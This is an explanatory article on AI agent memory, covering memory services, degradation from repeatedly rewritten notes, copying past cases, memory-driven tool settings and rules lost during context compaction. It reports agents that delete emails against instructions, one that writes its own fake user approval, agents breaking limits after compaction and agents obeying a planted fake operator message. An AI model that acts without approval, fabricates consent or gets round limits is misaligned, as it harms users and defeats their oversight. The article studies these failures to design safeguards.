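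MemForest's accuracy still depends on the model that extracts its facts. With a Gemma model from Google, only 12 percent of the extracted facts came from the assistant's side of the conversation. Accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said was 46 percent, against 84 percent with either of two Qwen models. Three systems that kept the raw dialogue available, including Zep, scored at least 89 percent on those questions whichever model they used. These results are more direct evidence than Peng's grid that what an extractor omits limits later answers.

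In a June 2026 comparison of 12 memory systems, Zhou and colleagues also found that systems take longer when each update affects more of the store. They measured the average time per question for eight of the systems, including a share of the time spent building the memory, and calculated a combined score for answer quality. LightMem and MemTree change only a limited part of the store with each update. LightMem took about 4 seconds per question and scored 48, while MemTree took about 16 seconds and scored 64. Mem0 took 36 seconds and scored 21.

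Local maintenance scores better relative to the time it takes, but it doesn't give the best answers. Zep and Cognee, another graph-based system, both scored above 84, taking 155 and 117 seconds per question respectively. Zhou and colleagues found that no design did best on every kind of task. For instance, Zep led on questions that drew on many sessions, while using the full history produced the most exact matches on database tasks.

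### Costs that grow with the memory

Omri and colleagues also increased one user's history from 64,000 tokens to about 1 million. Mem0's store took up only about 12 megabytes at the largest size, and retrieval barely slowed down. The systems differed much more in how many tokens they used to build memory. In Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX, which let the model control how it writes memory, token use grew faster than the history because the model searched and assessed a growing store each time it received new text.

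Letta is the successor to MemGPT and the closest of these systems to self-authored notes, because the model decides when to save something and when to look it up. On the 300 questions, it used about 26 times as much energy as BM25 and answered 28 percent correctly. This is weak evidence about stronger models, because the researchers had to limit Letta's tool calls to stop small models from making hundreds of duplicates. But it shows that maintaining memory still takes energy when the agent controls it.

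Slow writing can also leave the memory out of date. In another test, Omri and colleagues started a new session every five seconds. When sessions didn't wait for earlier writes to finish, Mem0 and several other systems answered from a store that was missing at least the latest session. Suppose the company's owner sets her 5,000-euro rule and the office assistant starts on a batch of invoices moments later. If the service is still processing her message, the assistant will read a memory that doesn't contain the rule. The operator can make the assistant wait or let it continue with stale memory.

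### Keeping the record and searching it

With a strong model, keeping the raw record and letting the agent search it can work as well as, or better than, deciding in advance what to keep. In the clearest example, Pi with Opus matched full context on the questions where both had the same information, for less than half the price. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that LightMem gave much better answers when it stored users' own words than when it stored summaries of each session.

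How well a system searches its record matters as much as what the record contains. MemPalace keeps conversations nearly word for word, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it retrieved evidence only once before the model answered. With a Qwen model it scored 60 percent on LongMemEval-S, behind Zep's 71 and MemForest's 82. An agent like Pi can read what it found, notice that something is missing and search again with different words. Models that search poorly, as GPT-4o-mini did, get much less out of the same record.

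None of this supports self-authored notes, because Peng's coding agents started each question in a fresh session with no notes from earlier ones. Notes can also leave things out, just as extracted facts can. The agents controlled retrieval, while the record stayed unchanged. The result supports letting a capable agent handle retrieval and keeping the source material where the agent can't alter it.

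Search does not replace all stored entries either. Peng's agents always started with a question, so they knew what to look for. An office assistant paying an invoice for 8,000 euros may have no reason to search months of conversation for a rule about approvals. Something has to show it that rule or block the payment, whether or not it searches.

### When a service still pays

A memory service makes the most sense when many questions concern the same stable history, because the cost of building the memory is spread over all of them. A company might, for example, expect thousands of questions about one set of past conversations. If it instead adds new material every day and rarely asks about it, it will keep paying for entries it doesn't use.

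Speed is another reason to use a separate memory service. Omri and colleagues measured less than 0.1 seconds per question for Mem0, compared with about 38 seconds when GPT-4.1-mini received the full history. A voice assistant couldn't keep a caller waiting that long, and an agent that searches a file in several steps may also be too slow for a call.

A service can also make a cheap model more useful. In Peng's test, GPT-4o-mini scored 74 percent with the full conversation and 89 percent with the facts that Opus had extracted for Mem0. An operator could use a strong model once to build the store, then a cheap one to answer from it. With enough questions, this could cost less than having a strong model search the record each time.

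Prepared summaries help with broad questions, such as what happened to a client over the past year. In MemForest, they made no significant difference in answering questions about single facts. For long periods of history, though, they were faster and more complete than summarizing the facts afresh. They began to save tokens after about 3 summaries of a person's full history, or about 12 summaries of eight sessions each.

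An operator who has one of these reasons to use a service can still keep the original messages. The service then answers common questions quickly, and the agent can search the messages when the extracted facts don't contain the answer.

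## What happens when an agent keeps rewriting its notes

Many memory systems have a language model revise its existing notes after each task to turn separate experiences into general lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Dylan Zhang and colleagues, May 2026, later revised) tests how well this works. The notes often helped at first but got worse as the revisions continued. In some tests, the agent ended up doing worse than it did without notes.

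### How errors build up

The revisions form a loop:

1. The model reads the current notes and the record of a new task.
2. It writes a new version of the notes.
3. Software stores the new version, often in place of the old one.
4. After the next task, the model reads that version and revises it again.

An agent's model usually sees each task's record only once while rewriting its notes. After that, it has only what its latest notes say about the task, so it can't restore details that an earlier revision dropped, and it treats mistakes that revision added as established.

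Small losses add up quickly over repeated rewrites. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite has a 98 percent chance of keeping a particular detail. After 50 rewrites, the chance that the detail is still in the notes is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. A single summary of the original record would have a 98 percent chance of containing it.

In a web article about the study, Zhang argues that rewriting is most likely to remove specific facts, because a model tends to write whatever is most predictable from the surrounding text. This is a conjecture, but it fits one of the study's examples, in which GPT-5-mini rewrote a note about a puzzle 50 times. The puzzle's solution was to recolor the largest object. The first version of the note included the step "compute a global metric (e.g., max size)", and the fiftieth began "Find the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute". Both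 versions are vague, but only the first mentions size, which is what a solver needs to measure.

### Solved puzzles that the model could no longer solve

Zhang and colleagues tested several published methods for turning past attempts into written lessons. The test environments included simulated household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and everyday apps (AppWorld). In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates, then declined through the hundredth. In WebShop, one method scored 0.64 with notes from 8 examples but only 0.20 with notes from 128, which was the same score as with no memory.

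The researchers also built their own test, ARC-AGI Stream. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles fall into six families based on which objects the program has to pick out, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame. Because the researchers know each puzzle's family and correct solution, they can check whether the model has mixed up unrelated puzzles in a note.

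GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it write notes from the correct solutions to those 19 and try the puzzles again. It still solved at least 18 when it wrote the notes in one pass over the whole set, but only 10 by the tenth round when it updated them after each puzzle. The paper's abstract gives 54 percent as the model's failure rate, but the body gives about 54 percent as its accuracy, which is closer to 10 out of 19.

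Over ten repeats of this experiment, the gap was smaller, with accuracy averaging 70 percent for notes written in one pass and 56 percent for notes updated after each puzzle. So one-pass notes reduced accuracy more than the single run suggested. The original score of 100 percent also exaggerates the loss, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it might not have solved them all on another try.

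A larger set of 33 puzzles gives better evidence. GPT-5.4 had solved each of them in at least half of ten runs without memory.

| Notes | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 rounds of updates | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The loss of 11 puzzles after the first round was probably not due to chance. A model that solves a puzzle half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of failing it ten times in a row. Yet average accuracy had barely fallen, so the model must have been solving the other 22 puzzles more often, about 83 percent of the time. The notes helped with some puzzles and kept the model from solving others. By the tenth round, much of that benefit had disappeared too, and the model solved the remaining 20 puzzles only about 64 percent of the time.

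Padding the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so longer prompts don't explain the decline. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with the damaged notes from 48 to 66 percent. The winning prompt included an instruction to treat a stored strategy "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule", so some of the harm came from the model relying too heavily on its notes.

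### How a lesson goes wrong

The paper describes three ways in which a rewritten lesson can fail.

The model may group experiences that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 saw 250 puzzles from all six families and ended up with two notes, both about the same family. The rule in both was to keep the objects with the most common shape. On a new puzzle that required keeping the largest object, the model followed the notes and got 2 of 10 test grids right, compared with all 10 without the notes. The model can tell the families apart, but when it has to write a lesson from every batch, it often merges them.

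Rewriting a note can also remove the conditions under which its lesson holds. One ScienceWorld note recommended a lighter, fire source or oven for tasks that involve changing the state of a substance, which is good advice for boiling water but not for freezing it. Or suppose one supplier always sends its invoices in two parts, and the assistant notes that it should wait for the second part before paying. If a rewrite drops the supplier's name, an assistant following the note would wait for a second part from every supplier.

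Keeping separate notes for each task reduces this problem. Over a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, the researchers compared notes drawn only from the current task with notes that combined all the tasks so far. The combined notes accumulated overgeneralized entries about five times as fast, as judged by a model.

Overfitting is the opposite problem, in which a lesson describes the examples too closely. When the researchers kept giving the model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

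Failed attempts can also produce false lessons. In another run, GPT-5.4 saw its failed programs as well as its successful ones. It mistook a recurring error in the failed code for a deliberate technique, even though seeing the failures could have helped it discard bad advice. Two of the five final notes described this invented rule and how to apply it.

### Which part of the update does the damage

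To find out why the notes got worse, the researchers restricted how GPT-5.4 could update them. It had to update them after every puzzle, and the table gives accuracy after 400 updates.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43% |
| Add notes while seeing the old ones | 50% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64% |
| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70% |
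| Keep the original solutions, with no notes | 77% |

These figures don't clearly show that rewriting notes in place is the most damaging step, as the paper claims. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 7 points, but accuracy with rewriting allowed varied by about that much between runs. Hiding the old notes as well raised accuracy by another 20 points. So the bigger problem may be that the model reads its old mistakes while writing new notes, even when it can't change the old ones.

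Hiding the old notes is impractical, though, because the model can't tell what it has already written and fills the store with duplicates. With updates after every eight puzzles, these notes eventually exceeded the context window. Letting the model add and delete notes, but not edit them, worked better than letting it only add them, and it kept the store smaller. An operator could enforce that rule with file permissions, without judging the notes' content.

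Updating less often also helped. Final accuracy was 59 percent when the notes were rewritten after every 32 puzzles, compared with 43 percent when they were rewritten after every puzzle. None of these changes did as well as keeping the original solutions. Anthropic's dreaming feature also works in batches, but the study didn't test it.

### Letting the agent choose

These results are evidence against forcing a model to update its notes constantly, but an agent that curates its own memory might choose a different policy. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies. An "episode" here is the record of one puzzle and its solution.

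- Under the forced policy, the model had to turn new episodes into lessons every round, and it couldn't keep the episodes themselves.
- Under the free-choice policy, it could keep an episode, delete it or use it to write a lesson.
- Under the episodes-only policy, it could keep or delete episodes but couldn't write lessons.

When the model could choose between keeping episodes and writing lessons, it kept as many episodes as it had room for and wrote few lessons. It generally solved more puzzles this way than under the forced policy. Almost all of the benefit came from the episodes. When the model could read only the lessons it had written, it did no better than with no memory. The episodes-only policy did at least as well as free choice.

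Ten-run averages in the appendix don't support the abstract's claim that agents allowed to keep episodes were twice as accurate as agents forced to write lessons. The agents with a choice scored 49 percent against 43 for the others when memory was updated after every puzzle, but 40 against 48 with batches of eight and 55 against 59 with batches of 32. Keeping the original solutions had a much clearer advantage, with 77 percent accuracy over ten runs compared with 39 percent for no memory, and the solutions didn't become less useful over time.

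So the study doesn't refute self-curation, because an agent can do well by choosing which episodes to keep, as long as it doesn't have to condense them. But it may be slow to collect examples of every kind. In one run, the model had seen 568 puzzles before its collection covered all six families, although it had room for dozens of examples.

The results from the other environments also don't fully support a rule to keep everything. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54 percent of tasks without memory and 90 percent with logs of past attempts. With three methods that wrote lessons without access to correct answers, it completed between 58 and 79 percent. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74 percent with one of those methods and at most 70 percent with any set of logs. A model had also condensed each attempt once before storing it in the logs. These comparisons support leaving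 an entry unchanged once a model has written it, but they don't rule out summarizing an attempt before storing it.

### Stronger models with full control

The revised paper adds a test that gave models much more freedom. Each ran in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and could freely inspect, revise and delete its memory. The models used their maximum reasoning budgets and answered 50 ARC-AGI Stream problems at each checkpoint.

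| Model | No memory | Best score | Updates before best score | Score after 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up below their no-memory scores, and GLM 5.2 lost all its gains. Claude Sonnet 5 was still above its no-memory score after 400 updates, although the paper describes all four models as falling to that level or below.

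The table probably exaggerates the declines somewhat. Each problem is worth 2 points, so GPT-5.5 improved by a single problem. The best score among several checkpoints also tends to be partly luck, so some decline would appear even if the memory stayed equally good. But chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point drops for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which managed its context window well in the study by Devoto and colleagues.

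Giving the job to separate memory software doesn't reliably prevent the decline. All seven memory systems the researchers tested, including Mem0 and Letta, showed the same kind of drop in at least one setting. On AppWorld, Mem0 finished 6 points below its best score with GPT-5.4-mini and 20 points below it with Claude Sonnet 5.

### Copying from past cases

Keeping episodes also has a risk, because agents tend to copy them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this "experience following" in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too. This helps if the earlier attempt was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the error and store the result as another bad example for later tasks.

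The researchers tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent looked up similar past tasks and used them as examples. The table shows each agent's success rate under four rules for storing new attempts.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
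|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every attempt | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

Storing everything was no better than storing nothing new, and it was clearly worse for two of the agents. To confirm that bad examples were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's past outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions grew over time, both when the agent stored every attempt and when a model decided which attempts to store.

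A second problem, which the paper calls misaligned experience replay, arises when two tasks look alike but need different answers. The old case is then a poor example even if it contains no mistake. For instance, the payments for a supplier's last ten invoices may all have gone to the same account, but that doesn't help the office assistant decide what to do when the supplier really changes banks.

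This helps explain why episodes did so well in the ARC-AGI Stream tests with known answers, where the stored solutions were correct. An operator can keep an office assistant's failed attempts in the raw record without letting the assistant use them as examples. But someone or something still has to tell the failures from the successes, and the strictest check in this study relied on correct answers that a working agent wouldn't have.

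### Preferences that change tool settings

An accurate memory can also do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how remembered personal preferences influence the settings an agent chooses for its tools. In one example, the agent remembers that a user likes to skim novels, so when the user asks it to merge a large product catalog, it chooses a quick validation check instead of a comprehensive one. Users may not notice the change because they rarely look at such settings.

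The researchers wrote 105 work scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. They paired each one with memories of the user's private life that suggested a trait, such as impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk. They ran each scenario with those memories, with neutral memories and with none, then counted how many of the important settings had a worse value than the one chosen without memory. Across eight models, neutral memories worsened 5 to 12 percent of these settings, while memories that suggested a trait worsened 38 to 83 percent.

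These rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because a model revised the scenarios over four rounds to make the effect as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues call the result a worst-case stress test. Some of the effect came from matching words, such as "quick" appearing in both a memory and a tool's list of options. When the researchers gave each scenario memories written for a different one, 85 percent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for GPT-5.4.

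They also looked for real tools with settings that might be vulnerable. An automated scan of 6,062 tools on 288 servers flagged 608, or 10 percent. The researchers copied 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools into a test environment, where they caused a harmful change in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a model made a software project public when it should have been private, exposing code that was subject to US health privacy law. A flagged tool has not necessarily gone wrong in use. But if 6 percent of unflagged tools are vulnerable, as in this small sample, the scan missed more than 300.

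Memory services can make the problem worse by removing context. The researchers repeated the test with Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem, which automatically selected what to store from conversations about the user's life. The systems often dropped the personal context and saved the preference as a general instruction. For example, "She hates waiting for a table at restaurants" could become "She prefers speed", which an office assistant might take as a reason to skip a payment check. Zhang and colleagues found the same loss of conditions in rewritten lessons, but here it can happen the first time a system saves a fact.

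Better storage wouldn't solve the whole problem. In the main test, each memory stated its personal context in full, and the models still applied the memories to work. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50 to 33 percent, still far above the 7 percent with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the original scenarios. But in 50 harder cases, where a memory's relevance was less obvious, it kept only 61 percent of the useful memories and let through 10 percent of the irrelevant ones. An operator would do better to use software to fix the value of any setting that must not change, such as whether a payment needs approval.

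### Training agents to manage memory

The models in these studies may have had little training in keeping notes, so their failures don't prove that every model would fail. Two projects from early 2026 teach memory management directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, built a system called AgeMem that gives the agent six memory tools. It can add, update and delete stored entries, retrieve them into its context window, summarize part of the context and filter out irrelevant messages. Training has three stages:

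1. The agent has a casual conversation and can save anything that looks useful.
2. Software clears the context but leaves the stored entries in place, and the agent has to deal with distracting messages.
3. The agent gets a question that it can answer only by using what it saved earlier.

The benefit of saving something may not appear until much later. AgeMem therefore makes several attempts at each task and gives each one a final reward based on the quality of its answer and memory. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Every step of the attempt, including the early decisions about what to save, receives that score.

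Yu and colleagues report that AgeMem outperformed other memory systems on five benchmarks of long tasks and stored better memories. This is evidence that a model can learn to curate its own memory. However, the training rewards a saved fact for helping with one later question. Keeping notes accurate through 400 revisions, for many tasks, is a harder test.

*Memex(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the rewriting. When the context gets long, the agent replaces it with a short summary and an index to fuller material in an outside archive, which is similar to the tagged archive in Devoto and colleagues' study. In one coding example, a summary of about 300 tokens replaces roughly 5,400 tokens of work, including program excerpts and a script that reproduces the bug. The agent learns through reinforcement learning when to compress, what to archive and when to look something up.

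Wang and colleagues report that the trained agent completed more long tasks while using a much smaller context. Its archive starts empty with each task, so this result doesn't show that the agent can maintain notes over months.

The archive's method is still useful for durable notes. The agent can write an archive entry in its own words or mark a passage by giving short snippets from its beginning, middle and end. Software then finds the marked passage and copies it exactly, using the middle snippet to check that it has the right one. The agent decides what to keep but doesn't have to reproduce it, so an account number or approval limit can go into the archive unchanged.

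## Rules that disappear when a long task is summarised

Repeated rewriting distorts an agent's notes over many tasks, but an agent can also lose a rule completely during a single task, when software summarises its history.

### How a summary loses a limit

A user often states a rule only once, at the start of a task. When the history reaches a set length, the software has a model summarize the work so far, and the summary replaces the older messages, including the one that stated the rule. If the summary omits the rule, the agent can no longer see it unless the software kept the original messages and lets the agent look them up.

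*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which summarising shrank histories of about 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens. Most of the summary covers the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. A limit on the agent's actions is easy to leave out because the task still makes sense without it. The paper calls such a limit a side constraint, meaning that removing it leaves the goal intact but changes which actions are acceptable.

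Asking a model to keep the rules in its summary doesn't reliably work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), coding agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The summary prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. As with rewritten notes, a rule missing from one summary rarely reappears in a later one. Results varied greatly by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7.

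Suppose the company's owner asks the office assistant to pay 60 invoices and tells it not to pay anything over 5,000 euros without her approval. After 41 invoices, the software replaces the history with a summary. The summary lists the 41 payments and gives the next step as paying the printer's invoice for 8,000 euros. It is accurate but omits the owner's rule, so an assistant that follows it will break that rule. A summary that mentions the owner's "concern about large payments" is hardly better, because it leaves out both the amount and the need for her approval.

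A later session can reload a rule saved in the memory store. But once the rule is in the conversation, the next compaction can remove it like any other text.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

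Yue blamed compaction, which her real inbox was large enough to trigger. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time, she said, "it lost my original instruction" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*).

This is her own explanation, and she wasn't sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because her question repeated the rule, so an agent that had lost the instruction could have given the same answer.

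The agent then added the rule to MEMORY.md, its long-term memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that information in this file effectively survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but like Claude Code's notes, it is still text that the model can fail to follow.

### Seven models after one compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect in simulated office tasks. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the agent received a request that would break the rule. Software checked the agent's final tool call for the prohibited action but did not execute the call.

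Chen's main experiment tested seven models under seven conditions. Each model had 27 episodes per condition, making 189 episodes per condition and 1,323 in total. The table shows how often the agents took the prohibited action in three of the conditions.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | Rule given, then compacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
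| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Agents that never received a rule took the prohibited action 47 percent of the time, often because the action was normal and helpful. Compaction therefore moved most models part of the way back to their behaviour without the rule. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse than that, but each figure comes from 27 episodes, so some of the difference could be chance.

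The agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38 percent of the 315 episodes where the summary left it out. These figures cover five of the models and include episodes in which Chen planted text designed to push the rule out of the summary, so they don't reflect ordinary summarisation alone.

Further tests with GLM-5.1 suggest that the missing rule was the cause. The model never broke the rule when it worked from a long, uncompacted history. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, and the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM's good score in the table also depended on using its own summaries. In a test on company rules, it broke rules in 7 percent of episodes with a summary it had written and 53 percent with one written by DeepSeek. An operator who uses a cheaper model for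 compaction would need to test that model too.

Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms. Those norms included bans on deleting a live database and disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often refuse to do without being told. But paying an 8,000-euro invoice isn't generally wrong, so only the owner's rule gives the assistant a reason to stop. The closest task in the study had a $100 spending limit, and violations there rose by 43 points.

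Every episode behind the 30 percent figure ended with a request to do the prohibited thing, and Chen kept the summaries very short, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary use. In a separate test, cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. On the other hand, the main experiment used only one compaction, and in another test violations reached 78 percent after four.

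### An agent that deleted emails despite a reminder

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's request using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user told the agent to continue. The researchers made 20 such histories and continued each one five times, with a different phrase each time, giving 100 sessions.

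The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the rule and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. The sessions shared 20 histories and summaries, so they provide less evidence than 100 separate runs would.

Compaction can also change the task itself. In one session, the request was for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

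The researchers then repeated the 100 continuations with the rule restated in the user's first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval, then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

A missing rule can't explain those 13 failures, because the agent had just received the rule again. Compaction may still have contributed, since the same model had obeyed the rule before it. If a summary describes the job as deleting emails, the agent has to weigh a reminder to wait against that description.

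### Real coding sessions

Summaries kept constraints more often in real work than in these tests. Salle and colleagues examined 44 coding-agent sessions in which the software compacted the history at least once. They used a model to identify 269 constraints that users had set before compaction. The summaries kept 81 percent of them, or about 76 percent according to a second model.

Summaries dropped 36 percent of the constraints about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6 percent of those about which features to build. The agent can often recover a feature requirement from the files it has been working on, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

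The researchers also checked whether agents went on to break the dropped rules. Among constraints that came up again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summaries had dropped (29 percent) and 26 of the 137 that they had kept (19 percent). If dropping a constraint had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 28 percent of the time, so Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropping rules causes violations. Their tests on rebuilding programs also gave an unclear result, with agents breaking a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6 percent of cases and a kept rule in 0.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually broke the rules before any compaction had taken place, so compaction couldn't have caused those violations.

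The coding sessions included only 24 dropped constraints, so they could easily have failed to show a real effect. The comparison also mixes different kinds of instruction. Most of the kept constraints concerned features or exact values, which an agent can get wrong through ordinary mistakes. Among instructions about how to work, agents violated 4 of 7 dropped ones and 3 of 19 kept ones. Among limits on what to touch, they violated none of 6 dropped ones and 1 of 19 kept ones. These counts are too small to support a conclusion.

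The controlled experiments are better evidence that losing a rule can cause a violation, because the researchers changed only whether the rule was present. The coding sessions better reflect ordinary use, where half of the dropped constraints never mattered again. Keeping a constraint in the summary did not guarantee that agents followed it, since in those sessions they violated about one in five of the kept constraints that came up.

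### Keeping the rule in the context

One remedy is to pin the rule. The software stores its exact wording separately, leaves it out of the text to be summarized, and copies it back into the context after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, pinning eliminated violations for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. In a separate test, they completed 99 percent of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90 percent when it was only in the conversation.

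An operator can get similar protection by putting a rule in the system message, the standing instructions that many agent frameworks exclude from compaction. Compaction did not increase violations when Chen put rules there, but it raised them by 50 points for rules in a user's message and 45 points for rules in a memory entry. The system message suits permanent company policies, but users usually set limits in chat as they go.

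Something therefore has to detect lasting rules in chat messages. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting rules to a list, which the software inserts after every summary. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of rules in three kinds of conversation, whereas ordinary summaries in their main tests kept 17 percent on average. When a model had to choose between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it, the list raised correct choices from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent.

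The small model was least reliable with constraints on actions, missing about 12 percent of them. The owner's rule is one of these, so she would be safer with a button or command that pins it directly. She would also need a way to change or remove pinned rules. Otherwise, if she raised the limit to 10,000 euros, the assistant would have two conflicting limits.

A model can still violate a pinned rule. Chen found that a fake message from the operator, claiming to replace the pinned rules, led to violations in 17 percent of episodes. Labeling the rules as impossible to override from the conversation reduced this to 10 percent. The model receives both the real rule and the fake update as text, and it can't reliably distinguish which one has the operator's authority.

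Differences between the tests may explain why pinning scored perfectly in Chen's main experiment while the inbox test had 13 failures after a reminder. Chen used different models and graded a single final action, whereas the inbox agent could take many more steps after the reminder and could go wrong at each one. A long payment run looks more like the inbox test.

### Enforcing the rule at the tool

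A remembered rule can influence what the model decides to do, while an enforced rule limits what its tools will do. The company could enforce the 5,000-euro limit in the payment tool:

1. The assistant asks the tool to pay a certain amount to a certain supplier.
2. The tool compares the amount with a limit in its own settings, which the assistant can't change.
3. If the amount is over the limit, the tool holds the payment and sends a request to the owner's phone.
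4. The tool releases the money only if she approves that amount for that supplier.

The result is the same whether the assistant remembers the rule, has lost it or has made up the owner's approval. Her approval must come from outside the conversation, because the assistant can write anything inside it.

The agent in the inbox experiment had a delete tool with no such check, and Wang and colleagues didn't test one. Because that tool was the agent's only way to delete emails, a working check for the user's approval would have blocked every deletion, both in the 30 sessions without a reminder and in the 13 with one. Yue's request only required the agent to read her emails and make suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough.

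A failure rate of 13 percent might be acceptable for a rule about formatting, but not for one about payments. If an assistant had a 13 percent chance of breaking the rule in each of ten independent sessions, the chance of at least one violation would be about 75 percent. Newer models may do much better than gpt-oss-120b, but an owner who relies on a reminder has to know how much better. The answer may change with every new model, summary prompt or type of task, whereas a check in the payment tool doesn't depend on any of these.

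The check has to cover every route to the same result. The assistant could split an 8,000-euro invoice into two payments of 4,000 euros, or use the bank's website if it has a browser and the password. The company would need to add up payments to each supplier and block the other routes. It would also have to keep the limit up to date, because the tool will apply an outdated amount just as strictly as a current one.

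Many instructions are too vague for software to enforce. Software can compare an amount with a limit or a recipient with an approved list, but it can't reliably apply instructions such as "be tactful with clients who pay late" or "question any invoice that looks odd". Other instructions are only partly enforceable. If the owner wants each invoice compared with the contract, software can confirm that the assistant opened the contract, but not that it made a sensible comparison. A second model could review the work, but it could make mistakes too. Pinning such instructions is better than relying on the summary to preserve them.

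It is also too much work to write an enforcement check for each limit that applies for one afternoon, such as "leave the Henderson emails alone". The operator can instead set a few general restrictions, such as requiring confirmation before the agent deletes more than ten emails at once. These cover some of the limits users will think of later, but they also interrupt harmless work, and a user who sees too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading.

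The owner should still pin the 5,000-euro rule even if the payment tool enforces it. With the rule in its context, the assistant can ask for her approval before an invoice is due. Otherwise, it will encounter the rule only when the tool holds the payment, and may then waste time looking for another way to pay.

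## Checking what is written and recording where it came from

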